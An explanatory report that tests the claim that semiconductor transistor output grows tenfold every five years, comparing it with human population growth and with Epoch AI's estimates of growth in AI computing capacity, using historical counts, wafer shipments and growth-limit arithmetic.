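# Semiconductor Output, Human Population, and How Long Exponential Compute Growth Can Last

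## The claim and the arithmetic of growth

Semiconductor chips process and store data in nearly every electronic device. Their basic part is the transistor, a microscopic electronic switch. For more than half a century, manufacturers have fitted more and more transistors onto each chip and made more chips. The claim is that the industry's yearly output of transistors grows about tenfold every five years, while the human population grows by about 4% over the same period.

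The comparison matters because of artificial intelligence. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that once AI systems can substitute for human workers, investment can enlarge the workforce as it already enlarges the stock of machinery. How fast factories make chips would then matter in a way that only human population growth used to.

### Transistors, wafers, fabs and compute

A transistor turns an electric current on or off. A chip the size of a fingernail holds billions of them, according to *The basics of microchips* by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print chip patterns. Transistors carry out calculations in logic chips and store data in memory chips. A count of the industry's transistors includes both, so a large part of the total does no arithmetic.

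To make chips, suppliers first melt silica sand and cast it into a cylinder of silicon, which they slice into thin discs called wafers. A fab (short for fabrication facility) then builds transistors and their wiring on each wafer, layer by layer. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and ASML's *How microchips are made* describes hundreds of steps, carried out in air about 10,000 times cleaner than outside air. Manufacturers then cut the wafer into small rectangles called dies, test them, and enclose them in a protective package with electrical connections. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) uses the word "chip" only for this packaged product.

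That last convention has a large effect on the numbers. The newest processor from NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, is the Rubin GPU, which has 336 billion transistors on two dies in a single package. Each die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Counting transistors per die gives half the figure that counting per package does, and a designer can double the package figure by adding a second die, without making any transistor smaller.

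Compute means the capacity to perform calculations, or the amount of calculation performed. The usual unit for the amount in AI is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) uses this unit to compare systems. Capacity is a rate, so it is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Because raw FLOP/s figures are unwieldy, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the rated peak speed of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022.

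### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that "chips" or "computing" grow exponentially may have any of four things in mind, and these have grown at different rates.

The most famous example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors per chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, first described the trend in 1965, when the count was doubling every year, and revised the doubling time to two years in 1975. Moore's law describes what engineers have achieved and is not a law of nature. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) finds that it has held for more than 50 years.

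The claim is about the number of transistors made per year, which is the number of chips made multiplied by the average number of transistors on each. That average is far below Rubin's 336 billion because the industry ships enormous numbers of simple parts. ASML gives a figure of 1.15 trillion semiconductor units for 2021. Moore's law alone cannot produce tenfold growth in five years, because doubling every two years gives a factor of only 5.7. Even if the average chip kept pace with Moore's law, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8, or 12% a year. The claim could therefore fail while Moore's law held if factories stopped expanding, or survive a slowdown in Moore's law if they expanded fast enough.

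Computing capacity sold per year depends on how many of the new transistors go into processors and how much calculation designers get out of each transistor. For AI chips, it has grown much faster than the claimed rate for transistors. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimates that the capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This pace is possible partly because AI chips can take a growing share of what fabs make. That source of growth is temporary, because the share cannot rise above 100%.

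Finally, the installed stock is all the capacity in working order at a given moment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total for AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The stock determines how much AI can run at once. It grows with sales and shrinks as chips wear out or become too costly to run.

The stock of compute and its yearly sales can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the world's stock of AI compute tripled while newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold. This gap is expected when sales growth is slowing, because the stock still reflects the faster growth of earlier years.

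The gap would widen if sales stopped growing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) considers a scenario in which chip production stays constant, with no better designs and no extra volume. Total compute still rises as older processors accumulate, until it reaches about seven times yearly production. As a simple model, suppose that every chip works for exactly seven years and that sales have been growing 2.5-fold per year. The stock is then the latest year's sales multiplied by 1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² and so on for seven terms, which comes to about 1.7. If sales now went flat, the stock would climb from 1.7 to 7 times yearly sales over the next six years, a further fourfold increase. So the amount of AI that people can run would keep growing for some time after chip production stopped growing.

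### Growth rates and the time to a limit

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it grows tenfold in five years, the yearly factor is the fifth root of 10, about 1.58, or 58% growth a year. Because each year's growth builds on the year before, dividing the total growth of 900% by five gives a yearly rate that is far too high, 180%. The doubling time is ln(2) / ln(1.58), where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 1.5 years (18 months).

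The eighteen-month doubling time appears in a popular version of Moore's law, due to Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was describing the speed of chips rather than the number of transistors on them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used the equivalent figure at a trade show in 2019, saying that Moore's law used to give tenfold growth every five years but had ended. His remark is hard to accept as a statement about Moore's law in the strict sense, because transistor counts have kept rising, including in Nvidia's own products, but it illustrates how the different quantities get mixed up.

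The same arithmetic gives the time until a growing quantity reaches a limit. Let H be the headroom, the factor by which the quantity can still grow before it gets there, and let g be the yearly growth factor. After T years the quantity has multiplied by g to the power T. Setting this equal to H and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(H) / ln(g)

Suppose a quantity can grow 1,000-fold before it reaches its limit. If it grows tenfold every five years, it reaches the limit after 15 years, because 1,000 is three factors of ten. At 2.5-fold per year, it reaches the limit in only 7.5 years.

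| What grows | Factor per year | Doubling time | Factor in five years | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population, at 4% per five years | 1.008 | 88 years | 1.04 | 880 years |
| Transistors per chip, under Moore's law | 1.41 | 2 years | 5.7 | 20 years |
| Transistors made per year, on the claim | 1.58 | 18 months | 10 | 15 years |
| AI computing capacity sold, at the pace since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 98 | 7.5 years |

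The time left before growth reaches a limit depends on the logarithm of the headroom, so large errors about the limit cause only modest errors about the date. If an engineer has underestimated a physical limit by a factor of ten, growth at the claimed rate for transistors lasts five years longer than predicted, and growth at 2.5-fold per year lasts two and a half years longer. Errors about the growth rate matter more. Someone who applies the AI-chip rate to a limit on total transistor output will predict that growth ends in half the time it would take at the claimed transistor rate.

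### The human side

The standard population figures come from the UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, which was still the latest edition in October 2026. It put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

GlobeChart's *World Population & Demographics* puts population growth at 0.84% for 2026, which compounds to 4.3% over five years. GlobeChart is an anonymous website and would be a poor authority on its own, but its figure fits the UN's totals. The UN projection implies an increase of roughly 1.8 billion people between 2024 and 2054, an average of about 0.65% a year, followed by only about 0.1% a year until the peak. One would expect a rate somewhat above 0.65% near the start of such a path. The "4%" in the claim is therefore about right for now, but will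 become too high.

Growth is slowing because women are having fewer children. The UN Population Division puts the global average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to hold its size in the long run without migration, and more than half of all countries and areas are already below that. The world's population will still rise for decades because past growth has left many young people who have yet to have children. The UN attributes 79% of the increase through 2054 to this momentum. The number of women aged 15 to 49 should keep growing until the late 2050s.

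The peak may well come sooner and lower. In an August 2026 paper, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author calculate that the population will peak in 2056 at about 9 billion, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They also think global fertility may have dropped below the replacement level in 2026, which has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The UN has moved in the same direction. It now estimates an 80% chance of a peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

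The disagreement hardly matters for the comparison with chips. Even under the UN's higher projection, the population in the mid-2080s will be only 26% larger than it was in 2024. Transistor output would grow that much in six months if it increased tenfold every five years.

### Why the growth must end, and why this gives no useful date

In *The future of growth*, the philosopher Vinding (2017) points out that exponential growth is common in nature but tends not to last, with examples from biology such as the growth of the human body. Vinding argues from physics that technology and the economy will not be exceptions. If an industry made just one Rubin processor this year and then increased its output of transistors tenfold every five years, in about 190 years it would have to make more transistors annually than the Earth has atoms (roughly 10^50). The real industry starts from a vastly larger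 output, so it would reach that point sooner.

This argument proves that the growth ends and gives a latest date, nearly two centuries away, for an industry confined to the Earth. The growth could still stop next year or continue for several more generations of engineers. In 1965, Moore expected the trend to last at least ten more years. Knowing that no exponential goes on forever would not have helped anyone work out whether it had ten years left or fifty. To get a date, one needs a particular limit, an estimate of the headroom below it, and the growth rate of the quantity it constrains.

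Even then, T is best read as the longest that growth could continue at the current rate. Growth usually slows as a quantity approaches a limit, so its graph bends into an S-shape. It can also slow when no hard limit is near. Human population growth, for example, is slowing because of how many children people choose to have, long before people have run out of room. Chip output could level off in a similar way if buyers decided that more computing was no longer worth the price.

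Growth also faces more than one limit, and the limits apply to different quantities. The size of atoms limits how many transistors fit on a given area of silicon, while the number of fabs limits how much silicon the industry can process in a year. Electricity supply mainly limits the installed stock, since chips draw power for as long as they run. Each limit has its own headroom and its own T, and the shortest T determines how long growth can last, unless someone finds a way around that limit first.

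## How many transistors the industry makes

Nobody records every transistor made, so any figure for the industry's output is an estimate. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) describes taking the world's production of every kind of semiconductor device, estimating how many transistors each kind contains, and adding up the results. Published counts of this kind are enough to test the tenfold claim up to 2018. For later years, wafer shipments and memory densities give a rougher estimate.

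### Gordon Moore's count

At a conference of chip engineers in San Francisco in February 2003, Moore said the industry was shipping about 10^18 transistors a year, or a billion billion (Moore 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). Shipments had grown about 300 million-fold over the period on his chart, 1968 to 2002, or roughly 80% a year. That works out to a tenfold increase about every four years, which is faster than the claim. For part of the 1970s, shipments had doubled every year, so factories made more transistors in a year than had existed at the start of it. The chart is in his slides for the talk, *No Exponential Is Forever*, and uses data from Dataquest, a research firm, and Intel.

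Moore illustrated the scale of 10^18 by comparing the industry's yearly output of transistors with the number of ants in the world, which the biologist E. O. Wilson had estimated at 10^16 to 10^17. In the early 1990s the industry made about one transistor a year for each ant, and by 2003 it made ten to a hundred. Moore also estimated that people printed 10^17 to 10^18 characters a year, counting newspapers, books, photocopies and computer printouts. The industry was selling about that many transistors, each for roughly the price of a printed character in the Sunday *New York Times*.

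### Hutcheson's and Handy's counts

The next widely cited figure is for 2014. Conversable Economist's *Moore's Law at 50* (2015) quotes an estimate by Dan Hutcheson, a chip-industry analyst, that factories made 2.5 × 10^20 transistors that year, or 8 trillion every second. This is 250 times Moore's figure of 10^18 for 2002, so output grew 58% a year, or tenfold in 5.0 years, which matches the claim. World population grew so little over those 12 years that it hardly affects the result. Yearly output per person rose from about 160 million transistors to about 34 billion.

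The match to the decimal place is partly luck, because Moore's figure is a round number. In another transcript of Moore's *No Exponential is Forever*, output is only "getting up near" 10^18, while the 2006 chapter puts it above that level. Tenfold growth took 4.4 years if the true figure for 2002 was half of 10^18, and 5.7 years if it was twice 10^18.

Jim Handy, another industry analyst, estimated how many transistors the industry had made since the first one in 1947. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, gives two of Handy's totals: 2.9 × 10^21 by 2014 and 1.3 × 10^22 by 2018. That is about a 4.5-fold increase in four years, which works out to 45% a year, or tenfold in about six years. Yearly output may have been growing by less than 45%, because a cumulative total grows at the same rate as yearly output only when growth is steady. When growth in output slows, growth in the total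 slows later.

Hutcheson wrote that the industry made more transistors in 2014 than in all the years before 2011 combined, which hints at the same slowdown. If output had been growing steadily by 58% a year, Hutcheson could have said the same of all the years before 2012. If 2011 was the latest year for which the comparison held, steady growth must have been between 38% and 47% a year, or tenfold in six to seven years. That range agrees with Handy's rate, but it is a lot to infer from one sentence, and Hutcheson may simply have picked a safe year. Moore also wrote in 2006 that the pace had "slowed recently".

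### A fourfold disagreement about 2014

Although their figures suggest similar growth rates, Hutcheson and Handy disagree badly about the level. To compare them, one has to turn Hutcheson's yearly figure into a cumulative total. If output grew by a factor of 1.58 each year, the total made by the end of 2014 is

2.5 × 10^20 / (1 − 1/1.58) ≈ 6.8 × 10^20

Handy's total for 2014 is more than four times Hutcheson's. Slower past growth would raise Hutcheson's cumulative total, but not enough to match Handy's. By Hutcheson's account, the industry made fewer than 2.5 × 10^20 transistors before 2011. Even if output in 2011, 2012 and 2013 had been as high as in 2014, the total would stay below 1.25 × 10^21, less than half of Handy's. The gap is even larger as of May 2014, when Handy published the estimate, because factories had yet to make most of that year's transistors.

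A third count is closer to Hutcheson's figure than to Handy's. In 2011 Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, said that the world had 5 × 10^18 transistors at the end of 2005 and 8 × 10^19 by 2010, and Webster (2011), in *Intel*, reports his forecast of 1.2 × 10^21 for 2016. (One sentence of the article gives 1.6 × 10^21 instead, apparently by mistake.) Working back from Hutcheson's figure at 58% a year gives about 1.1 × 10^20 for 2010, close to Otellini's number. Handy's total for 2014 is more than double Otellini's forecast for 2016. Otellini's totals also imply that the number of transistors grew between 2005 and 2010 at a rate of tenfold in just over four years.

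The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in how the estimates count flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. The industry usually reports memory output in bits, and a single flash transistor can store two, three or four bits. An analyst who counts one transistor per bit will get a flash total two or more times as high as one who counts physical transistors. That could explain much of a fourfold gap, though probably not all of it. This is a guess, because Laws and Conversable Economist present the estimates without a breakdown by type of chip.

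Mixing the two analysts' numbers is risky. Handy's totals imply that the industry made about 4 × 10^21 transistors in 2018. Comparing that with Hutcheson's figure for 2014 would suggest that output grew 16-fold in four years, doubling every year, but Handy's totals alone imply growth of about 4.5-fold. The 5.0-year figure has the same weakness because it combines Moore's count with Hutcheson's. If we instead use the 2014 output implied by Handy's totals, about 9 × 10^20 transistors, the time for tenfold growth between 2002 and 2014 falls to 4.1 years. The claim therefore looks about right for that period, and may be too cautious.

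The disagreement matters little for predicting when growth will end. If output grows tenfold every five years, it grows fourfold in three, so the disagreement shifts the date by three years at most. The current growth rate matters more, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### Wafer area since 2018

Handy's 2018 total seems to be the last count of its kind to have circulated widely. SEMI's *Vast Universe of Transistors, Worm-bot Innovation, Glass-Based Processor Enhancement* (2024) still repeated it six years later, and SEMI is the trade association for the whole chip supply chain. To estimate growth since then, one can split output into two factors:

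transistors made per year = wafer area used per year × average transistors per unit of area

SEMI tracks wafer area through the companies that supply blank wafers to fabs. According to SEMI (2026), these companies shipped 12,973 million square inches in 2025, up 5.8% from 2024. That is about 8.4 square kilometers of silicon.

Growth has since picked up. SEMI reported that shipments rose 13.1% year on year in the first quarter (April 2026 release) and 7.4% in the second (July 2026 release). In the third quarter they rose 13.4% to 3,756 million square inches, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).

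These rates overstate the industry's underlying growth, because it is recovering from a slump. SEMI (2023) put shipments at 3,741 million square inches in the third quarter of 2022, before they fell by 19.5% in a year. The wafer area shipped in the third quarter of 2026 was only 0.4% higher than in the same quarter of 2022. Chipmakers may have stored some of the 2022 wafers, in which case the area they used has grown somewhat more. Even so, nearly all the growth in transistor output over those four years must have come from the second factor, density.

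### Why memory dominates the count

Average density depends mostly on memory. The industry executive Wally Rhines found that almost all transistors are in memory rather than logic, according to a blog post by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software.

Memory needs so many transistors because each one stores very little data. In DRAM, the main working memory of computers, each bit needs its own transistor, paired with a capacitor that holds the charge. In flash, each transistor stores a few bits. Storing a film or a photo library therefore takes an enormous number of transistors, nearly all of them idle at any moment, while a processor reuses the same transistors billions of times a second. PCIM's *Final transistor count update of 2025* (2025) lists a flash module from the memory maker Micron with 5.3 trillion transistors, about 25 times as many as the 208 billion in an Nvidia AI processor.

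Another advantage of flash is that manufacturers now stack its transistors in layers, which multiplies the number above each square inch of wafer without shrinking them. In older, planar flash, the transistors lie side by side on the silicon surface, so fitting in more means making them smaller. In January 2020, the densest planar flash chip held 128 billion bits and the densest stacked chip, with 96 layers, held 1.33 trillion, according to the research firm IC Insights in *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (Design & Reuse, 2020). The firm expected 96-layer technology to reach 1.5 trillion bits that year, and 128 layers to reach 2 trillion. Going from 1.5 to 2 trillion bits is an increase of a third, as is going from 96 to 128 layers, so stacking alone would account for the gain.

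The transistor count consists mostly of memory, so it is a poor guide to processing power. It could grow tenfold because people were storing more video. Epoch AI put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Even if each H100-equivalent took 208 billion transistors, the count for a later and faster Nvidia chip, the processors would contain about 3 × 10^18 transistors altogether, or around 1% of what the industry made in 2014 alone on Hutcheson's lower estimate. The world's AI computing capacity could therefore grow tenfold without any visible effect on the transistor count.

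The AI boom may be holding down the number of transistors the industry makes. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of DRAM chips stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly. TechInsights' *Behind the Headlines* says that each bit of HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. A memory maker that moves wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM therefore produces fewer transistors.

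### An estimate of recent growth

IC Insights found that memory density was still rising in 2020, but more slowly than before. The number of transistors on a DRAM chip grew by about 45% a year through the early 2000s, then about 20% a year up to 2016. Flash density grew by 55–60% a year until about 2012 and by 30–35% a year afterwards. The Cadence post gives a slightly higher figure for flash, 40% a year, but that figure is for total bits sold, which also rises when factories make more chips.

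If transistors per square inch, averaged over all wafers, have kept growing at the later flash rate of 30–35% a year, total output grew at the same rate from 2022 to 2026, because wafer area was flat. At that rate, output grows tenfold in about eight to nine years. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, wafer area rose 13.4%, so output would have grown faster, at 47–53%, which is close to the claimed rate of 58%. Whether wafer area can keep growing so fast depends on how quickly companies build fabs.

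| Period | Basis | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | Moore's yearly output | about 80% | 4 years |
| 2002–2014 | Moore's yearly output, then Hutcheson's | 58% | 5.0 years |
| 2014–2018 | Handy's cumulative totals | 45% | about 6 years |
| 2022–2026 | Wafer area and assumed flash density | 30–35% | 8 to 9 years |

The last row is much less certain than the others. The density figures behind it stop in 2020, and flash may have slowed further since then. If it slowed to DRAM's 20% a year, tenfold growth would take more than 12 years. IC Insights measured bits or transistors per chip, which can rise because chips get bigger. Part of the gain in flash also came from storing more bits in each transistor, and going from three bits to four adds a third more bits without adding transistors. These errors make the estimate too high. A shift of wafers from other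 products to flash would make it too low, since flash has far more transistors per square inch than most chips.

Only a large error in the estimate would make the claim true for these years, though. With wafer area flat, average density would have had to rise more than sixfold between 2022 and 2026, or 58% a year, a pace that even flash kept up only until about 2012. Transistor output has probably been growing more slowly than tenfold every five years for some time, although still far faster than the human population. At a slower pace, the industry would also reach any limit on the number of transistors later. Growing 1,000-fold would take about 25 years at the estimated rate, compared with 15 at the claimed rate.

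### Why revenue is a bad substitute

Sales figures are much easier to find than transistor counts, but they can be a misleading measure of output. The research firm Omdia expects global chip revenue to grow by 94.1% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026). If output grew at that rate, and if it continued, the industry would be making ten times as much in three and a half years.

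Most of the increase in revenue comes from higher prices. Omdia attributes the growth mainly to DRAM and flash, which it expects to bring in more than half of all chip revenue this year. AI companies want more memory than manufacturers can supply, so buyers have bid up prices. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports Semiconductor Industry Association figures showing revenue of $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% on the second. Wafer shipments rose 5.1% over the same period. *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that September sales were 2.5 times their level a year earlier. Wafer area in the third quarter was up only 13.4% on the year. Transistor density did not double in that time, so the average price of a transistor must have risen, after falling for most of the industry's history.

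Memory prices can also collapse. As the pandemic-era boom in electronics faded, prices for DRAM and flash fell by half or more, according to The Next Platform (2026), and unsold chips piled up. Memory revenue then rebounded by 71.8% in 2024, while revenue from all other chips rose by 6.9%, according to Gartner (2025). Physical chip production doesn't change that quickly. Moore noticed in older data that revenue rose and fell with the business cycle, but the curve of transistors shipped had no "bumps and wiggles."

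Over several decades, revenue instead understates the growth in transistors. On Moore's figures, revenue grew about 80-fold between 1968 and 2002, or 14% a year, while the number of transistors grew 300 million-fold, because the average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to two ten-millionths of a dollar. Revenue also depends on what manufacturers put on the wafer. Moore liked to compare chipmaking to selling land, and in 2006 he priced silicon at about $2 billion an acre for microprocessors and $0.8 billion for memory. A company that switched an acre from memory to microprocessors would have more than doubled the revenue from it while making fewer transistors.

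### Where "tenfold every five years" comes from

The phrase is familiar from Jensen Huang's 2019 remark that Moore's law used to deliver tenfold growth every five years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. In the 2003 talk, Moore denied having given the 18-month figure: "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years." He credited it to David House, who expected processor performance to improve somewhat faster than the number of components on a chip.

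House was roughly right. Moore's chart of Intel processors from 1971 onward showed performance growing by about 50% a year, doubling roughly every 20 months. That is 7.6-fold growth in five years, compared with 5.7-fold for transistors per chip. Huang's tenfold is closer to the performance figure, and a processor designer would naturally be thinking of performance. His remark is therefore not evidence of how many transistors factories make, although output did grow at the rate he gave between 2002 and 2014. His view that the old pace is over also concerns performance, and it could be correct even if factories kept making more transistors every year, most of them for memory.

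## How fast AI computing capacity is growing

Most transistors are in memory, so measuring the growth of AI capacity requires counting AI chips separately. Nvidia, Google and other designers rarely publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from company accounts, prices and chip specifications. Most public figures for growth in AI capacity come from its data.

### From revenue to chips

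To estimate how many chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI processors and servers that Nvidia reports each quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price. For example, Nvidia reported $102.3 billion of this revenue in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. If about 80% came from the H100 and the similar H200, at roughly $28,000 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI's full quarter-by-quarter calculation gives 2.7 million for calendar year 2024.

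Prices are uncertain, with press reports for the H100 ranging from $20,000 to $40,000, but Nvidia's shipment figures provide a check on the result. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped, excluding China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. (He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million, but he was counting dies, and each package has two.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so replacing the model's figures with Huang's would add roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 6% of the world total at the time. Estimated growth would also be slightly faster, because the model undercounts the newer chips.

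There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its AI chips, called TPUs, through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI divides Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by an estimated price per chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates a total of 2.5 million Amazon Trainium2 chips, based on two data centers that held about 1.3 million, judged to be around half of the total. Its Huawei estimate relies on other analysts, whose figures for 2025 ranged from about 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

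Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives uncertainty intervals that mostly span a factor of about two. Errors of this size affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. For example, if every quarter's estimate is 30% too high, the growth rate is still right.

### What an H100-equivalent hides

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This puts very different chips on one scale, but it leaves out many differences besides peak 8-bit speed.

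"8-bit" refers to numerical precision, the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Halving the digits usually doubles the peak speed, so a capacity figure means little without the format. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now widely use that format to train and run models. The choice rarely matters within its data, since most chips speed up by similar factors when precision is reduced. It matters more in long historical series, where part of the growth in computing capacity came from using less precise numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialized 16-bit circuits made calculations roughly ten times faster.

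The measure also ignores memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, yet each counts as exactly one H100-equivalent.

Finally, the ratings are peak speeds. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the FLOP/s on a datasheet show what the hardware could process under ideal conditions. A real processor often sits idle while it waits for data from memory or from other chips. This would not affect growth rates if chips always achieved the same fraction of their rated speed. But when memory and communication improve faster or slower than arithmetic, growth in H100-equivalents can differ greatly from growth in useful work.

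### Why the estimate fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that capacity had grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months. In October, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that growth since 2024 was about 2.5-fold per year, below the January interval.

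The January and October estimates both measure new computing capacity. The October headline refers to new capacity, while the January one refers to "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the installed stock. But the January estimate also comes from a trend line fitted to quarterly sales. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the periods they cover.

The slower growth was already present in the January data, but a single trend line from 2022 onward blended it with the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT. During that surge, total quarterly chip sales rose 5.9-fold, from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later, which matches the October figure of roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Sales then rose from 925,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025, or 2.6-fold per year.

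A change in coverage probably also inflated the January estimate a little. The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so their chips appear all at once in the middle of the series. Epoch AI calls the effect minimal because these companies made less than 10% of the total in early 2024. In its table, however, they account for about 25% of the H100-equivalents sold that quarter. The table overstates their share somewhat, because it spreads Amazon's 2024 chips evenly over the year even though Trainium2 became available only late that year. If the three companies had held 25% of the market all along, the January estimate would fall from 3.3 to about 3. The October estimate avoids the problem because it starts in 2024.

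The 2.5-fold rate is also close to an older trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) collected data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar must have improved by only about 26% a year, and most of the growth came from buyers spending more. The dataset tracks the size of individual systems instead of worldwide sales, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that 2023 was the unusual year.

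### Is growth still slowing?

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant, meaning that ordinary variation around a constant growth rate could have produced it. The period contains only about ten quarters, and sales vary with the timing of new chip releases. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its Rubin generation when Epoch AI published the estimate, but had recorded no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter. Some of the apparent slowdown may be a lull between generations.

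Growth over a few quarters can be misleading, as Google's chips show. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and a shift to more powerful models accounted for the rest. The January data put TPU shipments at about 0.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, so growth over the full year was 2.5-fold, in line with the overall trend.

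For now, 2.5-fold a year seems the best single estimate. If growth has slowed to doubling every year, capacity sold would take 10 years to grow 1,000-fold instead of 7.5.

### The installed stock and the largest data center

Epoch AI's January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents relies on Nvidia's accounts only up to October 2025. If quarterly sales have kept growing 2.5-fold per year from their level in the third quarter of 2025, buyers would have added around 28 million more by the end of September 2026, bringing the stock to a little over 40 million. This extrapolation could easily be off by several million. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but that makes little difference while most of the stock is less than two years old.

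Not all of these chips are running. Epoch AI tries to count chips that sellers have delivered, and buyers may need more time to install and start them. Epoch AI gives no figure for this delay. If the stock grows 2.5-fold per year, a three-month delay would leave running capacity about 20% below the delivered total, and a six-month delay would leave it 37% below. A constant delay would not change the growth rate, but if builders fell behind in supplying buildings and electricity, the delay would lengthen and running capacity would grow more slowly than the delivered total.

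The largest AI data centers have grown faster than total sales. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the capacity of the largest one had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. At the start, a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Elon Musk's Colossus 1 reached 200,000 in February 2025, an Amazon site built for Anthropic reached 300,000 that June, and Meta's Prometheus reached 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to pass a million in July, and by November described it as the world's largest. The record can grow faster than the total because one site is a small part of it. The largest data center had about 3% of the stock at the end of 2025.

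### Capacity for running agents

Inference means running a trained model. In agentic inference, the model runs as an agent that works through a long task in many steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agentic inference has grown rapidly since November 2025 and now dominates inference traffic.

FLOP/s also describe this kind of work poorly. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the processors must fetch the model's parameters from memory, plus stored results from what the agent has already read and written. The benchmark that Quilici and colleagues released allows this history to reach a million tokens. Large models also don't fit on one chip, so several chips have to exchange data at every step. If the processors spend their time waiting for data, faster arithmetic does not help much.

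*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s. In November 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined the index with chip sales data. Capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The average H100-equivalent thus became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

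This reverses an older pattern. *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the speed of AI chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and the rate at which they could read it doubled about every four years. Two changes at Nvidia probably contributed. Most buyers now get Blackwell chips in racks that closely link 72 of them. The latest Blackwell model, the B300, also has around 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, although both count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

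Projecting the 4.6-fold rate forward would be risky. It covers a single year and one kind of work, and designers may not be able to repeat the gain from moving from small servers to 72-chip racks every year. But demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of compute is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents with long histories.

### How AI chips can outgrow the chip industry

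| What grows | Period | Factor per year | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors made, on the claim | – | 1.58 | 18 months | 5 years |
| Transistors made, rough estimate | 2022–2026 | 1.30–1.35 | 28–32 months | 8–9 years |
| AI capacity sold | 2023 | about 6 | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| AI capacity sold | 2022–2025 | 3.3 | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| AI capacity sold | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
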